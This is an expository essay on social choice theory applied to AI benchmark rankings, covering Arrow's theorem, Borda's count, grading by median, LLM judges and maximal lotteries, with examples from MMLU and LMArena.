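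Suppose a platform compares each pair of three systems, x, y and z, 20 times. If x beats y 12 to 8 and z 11 to 9, while y beats z 18 to 2, then y has 26 wins, x has 23 and z has 11. The model ranks y first, although x beats both rivals. Now suppose the platform compares x and y 1,000 times, x again wins 60 percent, and the other results stay the same. The model then ranks x first, because the comparisons between x and y dominate the fit. The order of x and y therefore depends both on their results against z and on how often the platform pairs the systems.

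None of this would happen if votes followed the model's formula. With enough votes, the fitted order would match every head-to-head majority, whichever systems were on the list and however often each pair was compared. Votes that form a majority cycle can't come from such a model, because the model's strengths always put the systems in order.

The Bradley-Terry model is fairer than a plain win rate when systems have met different opponents. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents it as a natural extension of counting wins to tournaments where competitors face opponents of different strengths.

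*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, keeps a fixed set of 20 reference systems and their results against each other. It compares each candidate only with those 20 and fits the model separately for each candidate, so adding or removing one candidate can't change another's score. But candidates are never compared directly with each other, so their order depends entirely on how each does against the reference systems.

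### Misreporting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Rules that use positions also give evaluators a chance to cheat. Suppose three people vote by the Borda count with four alternatives, giving three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. The first ranks them A-B-C-D, and the other two rank them B-A-C-D, so B wins by eight points to A's seven. If the first voter reports A-C-D-B instead, B drops to six points and A wins. The others can retaliate by reporting B-C-D-A. Then A falls to three points, and B ties for first place with C, which all three voters rank below both A and B. Borda reportedly responded to such complaints by saying that he intended his method for honest people.

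The political scientist Iain McLean defended independence by arguing, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability." His argument draws on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. The theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner from every profile of strict rankings and allows at least three alternatives to win. If no evaluator can ever get a better result by misreporting their ranking, then one evaluator is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

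The theorem can be derived from Arrow's. Suppose a rule is immune to misreporting and, for simplicity, that every alternative can win. If x wins and one evaluator then submits a new ranking in which everything that was below x is still below it, x still wins. Suppose w won instead. The evaluator's old ranking must put x above w, since otherwise the evaluator would have gained by submitting the new one. The new ranking then also puts x above w, so an evaluator who held it would gain by submitting the old one, and the rule would not be immune.

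We can use the rule to build a collective ranking. For each pair x and y, we move both to the top of every evaluator's ranking, keep their order, and place the winner above the loser. By the first step, one of the two must win, and the places of the other alternatives make no difference. The resulting ranking satisfies independence and weak Pareto. It also has no cycles, because if we move any three alternatives to the top together, the one that wins also beats each of the other two separately. By Arrow's theorem, this collective ranking has a dictator. The original rule's winner always comes first in it, so the dictator's favourite always wins.

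This derivation shows that immunity to misreporting implies independence, but McLean's argument also requires independence to give some protection against misreporting, and it doesn't guarantee any. The majority relation satisfies independence, but a group that uses it still needs a way to choose a winner when there is a cycle. Suppose x wins by default in that case, and three evaluators hold x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. The second evaluator, who likes x least, can get a better result by reporting z-y-x, which makes z the Condorcet winner. *Riippumattomuusehto sosiaalisen valinnan teoriassa*, a Finnish paper on the independence condition, also sets out to refute the argument from strategic voting.

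Some rules may still be harder to exploit than others, which matters when the evaluators are people, because human labellers, unlike accuracy tests, can lie to help a model they favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that training a reward model on many labellers' comparisons amounts to Borda's count, so labellers can have a reason to misreport. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces several ways of manipulating arena leaderboards to the same connection with Borda's count.

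### Rules in use for AI benchmarks

Two proposals from 2022 brought these rules to machine-learning benchmarks. To avoid averaging scores on different scales, Colombo and colleagues based their method on Kemeny's rule. According to Rofin and colleagues, methods based on Kemeny's rule often use Borda's count as an approximation. Their own proposal, Vote'n'Rank, offers eight rules, including Borda's count and Copeland's rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. Users can also give groups of tasks equal weight, so that a skill with many tests doesn't count for more than a skill with few. In their tests on two language benchmarks, adding systems changed the order of the existing ones less often under Copeland's rule than under Borda's.

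Rules without independence are now common. HELM and the embedding leaderboard use them, and so does LMArena, the best-known arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model (*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 2026). *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) provides Bradley–Terry and variants of Borda's count, along with a method based on grades.

The choice among these methods sometimes makes no difference. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models by how well they build interactive data dashboards, using 3,325 verdicts from a model judge on 120 tasks. Bradley–Terry, plain average win rate, and a statistical model similar to Bradley–Terry but with a different probability curve all produced the same order. But giving each topic equal weight swapped two closely matched models.

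## The case for grades instead of rankings

Borda's count uses the number of alternatives an evaluator ranks between x and y as a clue to how far apart the evaluator puts them. A more direct method is to have each evaluator grade every alternative on a fixed scale, as figure-skating judges, wine juries and teachers already do. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, argue that social choice theory went wrong by starting from rankings, and that Arrow's theorem shows only that judges without a common language can't reach consistent collective decisions.

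A grade contains more information than a place in a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one person who calls A good and B acceptable, and another who calls A good and B terrible. Both rank A above B, but they hold different opinions of B. Grades like these are still only ordered, so they don't show whether the step from terrible to acceptable is larger than the step from acceptable to good.

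Grades also don't have to measure satisfaction, which Arrow thought nobody could meaningfully add up across people. Balinski and Laraki point out that a judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits.

Arrow came to see grading as a real alternative to ranking. In a 2012 interview quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he described voters who call each option good, very good or bad. He acknowledged that his theorem did not cover this possibility and said that it "changes the nature of voting."

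### Arrow's conditions restated for grades

An aggregation rule for grades takes a list of grades from each evaluator and returns a collective ranking. Universal domain now requires a result for every possible combination of grades. Independence requires that if no evaluator's grade for x or y differs between two profiles, the collective order of x and y is the same in both. The wording of the other three conditions stays the same, but "ranks above" now means "grades higher".

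With an odd number of evaluators, three or more, sorting the alternatives by their median grade meets all five conditions:

- **Universal domain.** Any odd number of grades from an ordered scale has a middle one.
- **Collective ordering.** Each alternative gets one grade as its median, and the scale puts these grades in order.
- **Weak Pareto.** Suppose every evaluator grades x above y, and y's median is m. More than half of the evaluators give y at least m. All of these give x something higher than m, so x's median is also higher than m.
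- **Independence.** The medians of x and y depend only on the grades for x and y.
- **No dictator.** Suppose one evaluator grades A above B, and everyone else gives A the grade that this evaluator gives B, and B the grade that this evaluator gives A. The majority's grades are the medians, so B finishes above A. The same can happen to any evaluator.

This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the restated independence condition is weaker than the original. It lets the collective order of x and y change when somebody's grades change, even if everyone still orders x and y as before. Arrow's proof then fails at its first step, which uses a single profile to show that a coalition is weakly decisive. With grades, many profiles can produce the same individual orders of x and y, and the collective order in one profile doesn't determine the collective order in the others.

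Median grading is also stable when alternatives are added, as long as the evaluators don't change their existing grades. A teacher who grades on a curve may lower everyone else's grades when a brilliant student joins the class, and no aggregation rule can prevent this. A judge who sees one response at a time has no such reason to change earlier grades.

### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki consider methods that give each competitor a collective grade. They require a method to treat judges alike, treat competitors alike, adopt any grade the judges all agree on, never lower a competitor's collective grade when judges raise their grades for that competitor, and ignore the other competitors' grades. They prove that the methods that meet these requirements are exactly those that apply the same suitable function to each competitor's grades. The median is one such function, and so are the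 average and the lowest grade.

They object to the average partly because it depends on the numbers attached to the grades. Suppose three judges give x the grades 5, 1 and 1, and all give y a 2. Then x has the higher average, 2.33 to 2. If the organizers had labelled the same five grades 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, x would average 1.83 and y would lead with 2. The median puts y ahead under either set of labels. Denmark's school grades, which ran from 0 to 13 at the time, skipped some numbers to try to make each point represent the same difference in performance, but few scales have been designed even that carefully.

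The average is also easier to manipulate, as in the earlier example of tax rates. Under the median, a judge has no reason to misreport if they only want the collective grade to be as close as possible to the one they think is right. Balinski and Laraki prove that the only continuous grading methods with this property are those that order the grades from highest to lowest and always pick the one in a fixed position, such as the highest, the second highest or the middle one.

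Balinski and Laraki's argument for using the median grade goes back to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. A majority of judges would think any group grade above the median too high and any below it too low. With an even number of judges, there are two middle grades, and Balinski and Laraki choose the lower, which favours agreement among the judges. For example, a wine with two 3s beats a wine with a 1 and a 5, but would lose to it if they chose the higher.

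Medians often tie when there are only a few grades. In Balinski and Laraki's full method, majority judgment, the organizers remove one copy of the median grade from each tied alternative, find the medians of what remains, and repeat until they differ. For example, suppose five judges grade x and y as follows:

| | Grades, lowest to highest | First median | Grades left | Second median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
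| x | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 2 |
| y | 1, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |

So y finishes above x. Two alternatives remain tied only if they received the same collection of grades. The tie-break preserves Arrow's restated conditions because it gives each alternative its own sequence of medians and compares these sequences in dictionary order, by the first term where they differ. With only two grades, approve and disapprove, the method ranks alternatives by their number of approvals.

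In a trial at a 2006 wine competition in Bordeaux, juries of up to five judges graded 1,247 wines. A preliminary evaluation found that the method distinguished the wines correctly, given the traditional aims of such competitions. But 97 percent of the grades fell into three of the five levels, and the evaluator recommended a scale with more levels.

Balinski and Laraki claim in their 2010 book *Majority Judgment* that the method is superior to all known alternatives. But it can contradict almost every judge's preference between two options. Suppose one judge gives A a 3 and B a 2, half of the others give A a 3 and B a 4, and the rest give A a 1 and B a 2. A wins with a median of 3 to B's 2, although every judge but one prefers B. This can happen with any odd number of judges, three or more. A defender can answer that most judges think A deserves at least a 3 and most think B does not. That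 answer is unlikely to satisfy anyone who sees the task as choosing between A and B rather than certifying their quality.

The protection against misreporting also weakens when a judge cares more about who wins than about the grades. Balinski and Laraki prove that none of their grading methods can completely prevent this kind of manipulation. If a judge prefers A but B has the higher median, the judge can never both raise A's median and lower B's. The judge can raise A's median only if their honest grade for A is at or below it, and can lower B's only if their honest grade for B is at or above it. A judge who met both conditions would have graded B above A, and so would not prefer A. But changing just one median may be enough to change the winner.

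### When judges' thresholds differ

Everything so far assumes that a 3 from one judge means the same as a 3 from another. The next example shows how much depends on this. Three judges grade A and B on a five-point scale, and then the second judge applies a harsher standard:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original grades | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B, original grades | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
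| A, after judge 2 turns harsher | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, after judge 2 turns harsher | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At first A wins, although two of the three judges prefer B to A. B wins after the change, with every judge still putting A and B in the same order as before.

If the second judge now thinks less of both alternatives, the group has new information and may reasonably change its verdict. But suppose the judge has always thought A worth 60 points out of 100 and B worth 70. If the judge requires 50 points for a 3 and 65 for a 4, A gets a 3 and B gets a 4. If the judge instead requires 65 points for a 2 and 80 for a 3, A gets a 1 and B gets a 2. The winner then depends on where one judge sets the cutoffs between grades.

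The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that the difficulty is general. According to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem, if judges may have very different thresholds, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

Arrow's impossibility returns if the organizers can't distinguish a harsh judge from one with a low opinion, and therefore require the collective ranking to depend only on how each judge ranks the alternatives. Let x and y be any two alternatives, and suppose first that each judge gives every other alternative the same grade as the lower of x and y. In such profiles, a judge's order of x and y determines that judge's whole ranking, so the collective order of x and y can depend only on how the judges order x and y. Under the restated independence condition, the grades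 of the other alternatives don't affect the collective order of x and y, so the same holds in every profile. This is Arrow's original independence condition. If there are at least three alternatives and at least three grades, the judges can express every ranking of any three alternatives. The proof of Arrow's theorem requires only that much variety, so one judge must be a dictator.

The argument does not work with two grades. Counting approvals always gives a ranking, and this ranking is the same as the majority relation, because judges who approve both alternatives or neither do not change the difference between their counts. The count therefore meets the organizers' requirement. The result still depends on each judge's threshold for approval, because a judge who slightly prefers B to A may approve both, neither or only B.

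Balinski and Laraki accept that their method needs a common language, and prove a version of Arrow's impossibility for the case in which each judge's scale may stretch separately. Without a common language, they argue, judges are like world leaders negotiating without translators. They suggest borrowing scales that people already use, such as school grades, and finding out by experiment which words work. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that they never say precisely what sharing a language requires. The median can be useful even if judges don't completely agree on thresholds. In the example, if the second judge were one grade harsher, giving 2 and 3, A and B would tie at 2 and A would still win on the tie-break.

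### Which comparisons a rule needs

Amartya Sen gave these questions a general form in 1970. In his framework, each evaluator i gives every alternative x a numerical score, U_i(x), and the aggregation rule turns these scores into a collective ranking. Sen expresses an assumption about what the scores mean as a list of changes to them that preserve their information. The rule must return the same ranking after any such change. In the table, a and each a_i are positive numbers, and b and each b_i are any numbers.

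| What is meaningful | Changes that leave the information the same | Examples of rules that are unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator's order only | A separate increasing function for each evaluator | Copying one evaluator's ranking |
| Relative sizes of gaps within one evaluator's scores | a_i × U_i + b_i | Copying one evaluator's ranking |
| Levels across evaluators | The same increasing function for everyone | Median, lowest score |
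| Sizes of gaps across evaluators | a × U_i + b_i | Sum |
| Levels and gaps across evaluators | a × U_i + b | Sum, median, lowest score |

The top row is Arrow's own assumption. The row below it describes cardinal scores without comparability, such as temperatures from thermometers whose zero points and degree sizes are unknown. Sen's Theorem 8*2 shows that Arrow's impossibility remains even with the extra information in these scores.

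The reason is that independence restricts a rule to two scores from each evaluator when it orders x and y. Suppose an evaluator scores x and y at 90 and 10 in one profile, and at 51 and 50 in another. Dividing the first pair by 80 and adding 49.875 gives the second, so without comparability the two pairs contain the same information. Some choice of a_i and b_i does this for any two pairs of scores in the same order. The collective order of x and y can therefore depend only on how each evaluator orders them, which is Arrow's condition again. An evaluator's scores can show that one gap is larger than another only if they include a third alternative, and independence excludes that alternative's score.

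Organizers sometimes try to make evaluators' scores comparable by rescaling each evaluator's scores so that the worst alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose one evaluator scores x, y and z at 80, 60 and 40, and another scores them at 50, 60 and 0. After rescaling, x leads y by 1.83 to 1.5. If the second evaluator raises z from 0 to 50, x's rescaled score from that evaluator drops from 0.83 to 0, and y leads by 1.5 to 1. The order of x and y has changed even though neither evaluator changed a score for x or y, so rescaling gives up independence, much as Borda's count does.

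Many rules become available when scores are truly comparable between evaluators. If the gaps between scores are comparable, a group can add the scores, as classical utilitarianism adds people's welfare. If the levels are comparable, it can rank alternatives by their lowest score, much as John Rawls held that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare. With two or more evaluators, both rules satisfy Arrow's restated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sen's view that a planner evaluating social arrangements may be justified in using comparable welfare measurements, and may even need them. It adds that relying on rankings alone is easier to defend in voting.

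The sum and the median rely on different comparisons, so they fail in different circumstances. In the earlier example, A has a total of 9 and B has 7. When the second judge turns harsher, both lose two points and A still leads, because subtracting the same number from all of one judge's grades never changes the difference between totals. The winner by median did change. Suppose instead that the first judge uses less of the scale, giving A a 3 instead of a 5 and B a 2 instead of a 1. B now leads by 8 to 7 in total, but A still has the higher median, by 3 to 2. The sum is therefore safer when judges differ in overall severity, and the median is safer when a few judges use extreme grades.

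On the Formal Logic subject of MMLU, the evaluators are accuracy, response time and answer length, which have no common scale. The median of 0.65, 0.49 seconds and 1.17 bytes is therefore meaningless. Before taking a median, the organizers would have to decide which response time is as good as an accuracy of 0.65.

Measurements with a true zero offer one way around this, because only their units are arbitrary. Dividing each model's accuracy by its time and its length gives about 1.13 for GPT-4, 0.98 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for Qwen1.5, and changing seconds to milliseconds does not change this order. For positive scores, ranking by such a product satisfies all of Arrow's restated conditions. But it assumes that doubling the speed counts exactly as much as doubling the accuracy, and nothing in the measurements supports that assumption.

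### When the result must also be a classification

A group may want a grade for each alternative and not just a ranking. The median provides one, but only if any combination of collective grades is acceptable. Suppose a school requires three examiners to use each of the grades A, B and C at least once, and requires the final grades to do the same. Three students receive these grades:

| | Examiner 1 | Examiner 2 | Examiner 3 | Median |
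|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student x | A | C | B | B |
| Student y | B | A | C | B |
| Student z | C | B | A | B |

Every student gets a B, so the final grades break the rule that every examiner followed. With three students and three grades, each examiner's list amounts to a strict ranking, and the three lists together are the rankings in Condorcet's paradox.

François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved an impossibility theorem in 2016 for evaluators who sort objects into three or more categories, when every individual and collective classification must put at least one object in each category. If the collective category of each object depends only on where the evaluators put that object, and the group follows unanimous classifications, then one evaluator dictates the result. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman had studied a more general problem in 2010, in which a group must take a position on each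 of several issues and only some combinations of positions are allowed. They required the group to decide each issue separately and to adopt only positions that at least one member holds. For many sets of allowed combinations, only dictatorships meet these requirements. One example is assigning candidates to jobs when no two candidates can have the same job.

These theorems don't apply to majority judgment as Balinski and Laraki define it, because it lets every competitor receive any grade. They do apply if organizers add quotas, such as a fixed number of medals or a requirement that at least one system fail.

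### Grades from model judges

Grades based on shared thresholds are comparable, but they can still be wrong. This matters when a language model judges free-form answers, because organizers usually want to know how good the answers really are. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask when a judge's scores are enough to recover the true ranking of the systems if nobody has correct scores to check them against. They define the true ranking by each system's average true score and assume unlimited questions, so that chance doesn't affect the results.

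Their main assumption is that the judge makes the same kinds of errors with every system. For example, if it gives a passing score to 20 percent of one system's wrong answers, it does the same for every other system. They also assume that the better an answer really is, the less likely the judge is to give it the lowest score.

With two levels, pass and fail, these assumptions are sufficient. Suppose the judge passes a share s of the good answers and a smaller share f of the bad ones. A system whose answers are good with frequency p then has a pass rate of

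f + p × (s − f),

which rises with p. Sorting the systems by pass rate therefore gives the true ranking, even if nobody knows s or f and the judge is often wrong. Vossler and colleagues also allow a judge to treat its own answers differently. The true ranking is then still recoverable with at least two judges and four systems.

With three or more levels, this is no longer true in general. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3 and gives two systems the following scores:

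| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | True average if the judge is always right | True average if the judge misjudges middling answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| System Y | 35% | 40% | 25% | 1.90 | 2.14 |

In the last column, the judge correctly scores every answer that deserves a 1 or a 3. Answers that deserve a 2 get a 1 in 40 percent of cases, a 2 in 50 percent and a 3 in 10 percent. Given Y's scores, 80 percent of its answers must then deserve a 2, 3 percent a 1 and 17 percent a 3, for an average of 2.14. Both kinds of judge satisfy the assumptions and produce exactly the same scores but imply opposite rankings, so more questions would not help to choose between them.

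Vossler and colleagues prove this kind of result geometrically. Each system's shares of the three scores add up to one, so the system is a point in a triangle. The judge's typical mixes of scores for answers that deserve a 1, a 2 and a 3 are the corners of a smaller triangle, which must contain all the systems. Usually many smaller triangles fit, and they can imply different rankings. Adding judges does not generally remove the problem. The result supports practitioners' informal belief that model judges work better with two levels than with more.

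Rankings from multi-level scores can still be reliable. If one system gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, their order is the same under nearly any plausible assumption about the judge. Vossler and colleagues therefore recompute rankings under a range of such assumptions and check whether they change. They tested this on five benchmarks, using two deliberately imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on three of them. When they allowed the judges' errors to vary strongly from system to system, the rankings on three of the benchmarks hardly changed, and their correlations with the original rankings stayed above 0.95. Two of those three benchmarks use multi-level scores. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems with three score levels, where many systems have similar scores.

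They also compared their 95 percent intervals for each system's rank with intervals from the bootstrap, a standard method that accounts only for the limited number of questions. On Omni-MATH, the bootstrap intervals contained the reference rank for 37 percent of the systems, and the wider intervals that allow for judge error did so for 74 percent. (The reference ranks there come from a model judge that could see the correct solutions, so they may contain errors too.)

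The rankings changed most on MMLU-Pro, where answers are either right or wrong and the correlation fell to 0.77. Two-level scoring guarantees the true ranking only if the judge errs in the same way with every system. A judge that is more lenient towards one system's style can raise that system's pass rate without its answers improving.

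## The case for giving up a single complete ranking

Restricted domains, Borda's count and grades all keep Arrow's requirement that the result be a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow first justified this requirement on the grounds that a group's choices should reflect rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this transfers a property of individual choice to groups. In 1963 Arrow added that transitivity stops a group's choice from depending on the path taken to reach it.

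The Formal Logic cycle shows what he meant. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. Suppose two teams each compare two of the models by majority, and the winners then meet in a final. If one team compares GPT-4 with Qwen1.5 and the other compares Qwen1.5 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 wins the final against Qwen1.5. If the first team compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 instead, Qwen1.5 wins the final against GPT-3.5.

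Charles Plott worked out this idea in 1973 and found that preventing such path dependence does not require a full ranking. A transitive "above" relation is enough, even if "level with" is not transitive.

### Intransitive ties and oligarchy

Allowing intransitive ties seems a small concession. One model may be too close to a second to separate, and the second too close to a third, even though the first is clearly better than the third. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that if such ties are allowed, a rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. When the evaluators' rankings contain no ties, his rule puts x above y if every evaluator does, and ties them if the evaluators disagree. On Formal Logic, it ties all three models.

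Sen noted that few people would find this rule attractive. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, showed that the alternatives are no better by proving that every such rule has an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group of evaluators that gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any strict verdict against their own preference. Gibbard wrote the paper in the academic year 1969–70, after attending a Harvard seminar taught by Arrow, Sen and John Rawls, for which he had written an earlier paper on the subject (Weymark, 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard’s Harvard Seminar Paper*).

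For strict individual rankings, the proof reuses the coalitions from the proof of Arrow's theorem. The step from one pair to every pair still holds, because it needs only "above" to be transitive. Now take two decisive coalitions, C and D, and the following profile:

| Evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| In both C and D | x, then y, then z |
| In C only | z, then x, then y |
| In D only | y, then z, then x |
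| In neither | z, then y, then x |

The result puts x above y because C is decisive, and y above z because D is, so it puts x above z. Only the evaluators in both coalitions rank x above z. By weak Pareto, at least one such evaluator exists. Together, these evaluators are weakly decisive for x over z, so they are decisive over every pair. With finitely many evaluators, the members shared by all decisive coalitions therefore form a decisive coalition, which is the oligarchy.

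Each member of the oligarchy has a veto. Suppose a member ranks x above y but the result puts y above x. Then the evaluators who rank y above x are weakly decisive for y over x, so they are decisive over every pair. But their coalition leaves out a member of the oligarchy, which is impossible because every decisive coalition contains the whole oligarchy.

Arrow's proof reduces the coalition to a single dictator by inferring that x is above z whenever x is above y and y is level with z. Without that inference, the oligarchy can have any number of members. If the rule treats all evaluators alike, they all belong to the oligarchy, and for strict rankings the only such rule is Sen's. On a leaderboard built from MMLU's 57 subjects, two models would then be level if their order in even one subject differed from their order in the rest. Leaving such pairs unranked instead of level doesn't remove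 the oligarchy, because the proof never assumes that the combined ranking compares every pair.

### Excluding only cycles

A weaker requirement is that the strict verdicts never form a cycle. Blau and Deb (1977) explain in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* that this is enough to make a choice, because every finite list then contains at least one alternative that no other beats.

Requiring a large enough majority prevents cycles. With m alternatives, the rule places x above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of the evaluators rank x higher. A cycle has at most m comparisons, and fewer than 1/m of the evaluators fail to support each one. At least one evaluator would therefore have to support them all, which is impossible because a coherent ranking contains no cycle. With 57 subjects and three models, the required majority is 39 subjects. With 20 models it is 55, and with 57 or more models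 it is all 57, so every subject has a veto again.

Blair and Pollak (1982) proved that other rules have the same difficulty. If a rule excludes cycles and meets universal domain, independence and weak Pareto, and there are more alternatives than evaluators, then some evaluator can veto at least a certain share of the pairwise verdicts. That share approaches 100 percent as the number of alternatives grows. If a benchmark used such a rule to rank dozens of models by three metrics, one metric could veto most of the verdicts.

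An arena has far more voters than models, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. But Ferejohn and Grether (1977), in *Some new impossibility theorems*, describe a 1972 result by Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein that doesn't depend on the number of voters relative to models. If the rule must also meet May's requirement of positive responsiveness, some evaluator has a veto over every pair. Large-majority rules avoid giving anyone such a veto only because most changes of a single vote don't affect their results.

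### Choosing without ranking

These theorems still require a verdict on every pair. In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) questions the assumption behind this requirement, which he calls fixity. Under fixity, a single social preference relation determines the choice from every list of available alternatives. He argues that Arrow's case for independence undermines fixity. If only preferences among the available alternatives should matter, there is little reason to require choices from different lists to follow one relation.

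A rule can instead return a winner or a shortlist from a given list. The simplest rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and nothing otherwise. Another returns the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it by majority. There is always exactly one such set. The whole list qualifies if no smaller group does. Two different groups can't both be smallest, because each would have a member outside the other, and those two members would have to beat each other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set.

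A more cautious shortlist contains every alternative that no other dominates. One alternative dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The table shows the results of these rules for the two MMLU examples and for the nine-task benchmark, with and without its fourth model.

| | Formal Logic | Human Aging | Nine tasks, three models | Nine tasks, four models |
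|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | None | GPT-4-0613 | None | None |
| Smith set | All three | GPT-4-0613 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Undominated | All three | All three | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Model 4 is in the Smith set because it beats model 3, even though model 2 does better than model 4 on every task. The undominated set excludes model 4 because model 2 dominates it. Whether one model dominates another depends only on those two models' results, so adding a model can remove others from the undominated set but can't return any to it. Choosing in stages gives the same set whatever the order of the stages.

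However, the undominated set is often too large to be useful. If ten models have independent random ranks on each criterion, on average about 2.9 are undominated with two criteria and 5.1 with three, and with 57 criteria all ten almost certainly are. Real criteria are correlated, which makes the set smaller, but a poor model stays in it if it happens to do best on a single test.

### Maximal lotteries

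A maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability. Germain Kreweras proposed the method in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models.

The probabilities come from a game. Two players each name a model without knowing the other's choice. A player's payoff is the number of tasks on which their model beats the other's, minus the number on which it loses. In the nine-task example with three models, model 1 beats model 2 by 3 (six tasks to three), model 2 beats model 3 by 5, and model 3 beats model 1 by 1. Whichever model a player always names, the opponent can name one that beats it, so a player does better by choosing at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. If p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities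 of the three models, they have to satisfy

- p3 − 3 × p2 ≥ 0, in case the opponent names model 1;
- 3 × p1 − 5 × p3 ≥ 0, in case the opponent names model 2;
- 5 × p2 − p1 ≥ 0, in case the opponent names model 3.

The lines above, taken from last to first, give p1 ≤ 5 × p2 ≤ 5/3 × p3 ≤ p1. All of these are therefore equal, so p1 is five times p2 and p3 is three times p2. The lottery is 5/9 for model 1, 1/9 for model 2 and 3/9 for model 3. Each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

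Model 4 loses to model 1 by 3 and to model 2 by 9, and beats model 3 by 5. Against an opponent who names model 4, the old lottery gains 5/9 × 3 + 1/9 × 9 − 3/9 × 5 = 1 on average, so it is still maximal. It is also the only maximal lottery, since any lottery that gave model 4 some probability would lose to it on average. The probabilities of models 1, 2 and 3 therefore stay at 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, and model 4 gets zero. Under mean win rate, adding model 4 moved model 2 ahead of model 1.

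Khalaf and colleagues list several general properties of this kind. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. If someone enters an exact copy of a model, the two share that model's probability and the others keep theirs. Borda's count does not have this property. In the three-model example, a copy of model 3 would give model 2 seven more wins and model 1 only four, breaking their tie. A lottery that is maximal for each of two groups of evaluators is also maximal when the groups merge. According to Khalaf and colleagues, no rule without randomness can have both this property and the one about copies.

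However, maximal lotteries don't meet every condition related to independence. Suppose model 3 rises from last to first on two of the four tasks that rank the models 1, 2, 3. The order of models 1 and 2 stays the same on every task. But model 2 now beats model 3 by only 1, and model 3 beats model 1 by 5, so the probabilities of models 1 and 2 swap, becoming 1/9 and 5/9. If we read a higher probability as a higher rank, this violates Arrow's independence condition.

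The lottery also fails stability under added alternatives. Suppose model 1 beats model 2 and so gets all the probability. If a new model beats model 1 but loses to model 2, the three models form a cycle, and each gets some of the probability, including model 2. If the organizers recompute the lottery for each list of available models, it ignores evidence about unavailable ones, but so does Borda's count when recomputed in the same way.

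### When groups of users disagree

A maximal lottery can also change abruptly when the mix of users changes. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary groups and three models. English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 percent to 20. Spanish-speaking users agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. If English speakers cast 51 percent of the votes, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If they cast 49 percent, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent each and model 2 about 1 percent.

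Their remedy is a "robust" lottery, which does as well as possible under the worst mix of groups within a set range. A parameter sets how much of the weight may move between groups, from none, which gives the ordinary maximal lottery, to all of it. If any mix is possible in the example, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability two thirds and model 2 with probability one third. This lottery wins at least 40 percent of comparisons in each group against any opponent, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20 percent against model 3 among Spanish speakers. The lottery never picks model 3, because model 2 beats it in both groups and already protects against it.

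To test this on real votes, Khalaf and colleagues used a public LMArena release of about 136,000 comparisons from April to July 2025. They kept 23 of the 53 models, so that each pair had enough votes, and the four most common prompt languages. That left 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. LMArena publishes no information about the voters, so the researchers used prompt language as a proxy for the kind of user.

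The ordinary lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When any mix of languages was possible, the robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back from the fitting, greater robustness raised the win rate in the language where the lottery did worst and modestly lowered it in the languages where it did best. It also reduced overfitting, narrowing the gap between the win rates on the fitted and held-back votes from about 6 percentage points to about 2. Votes from another platform, HUMAINE, grouped by the voters' ethnicity, showed a similar trade-off.

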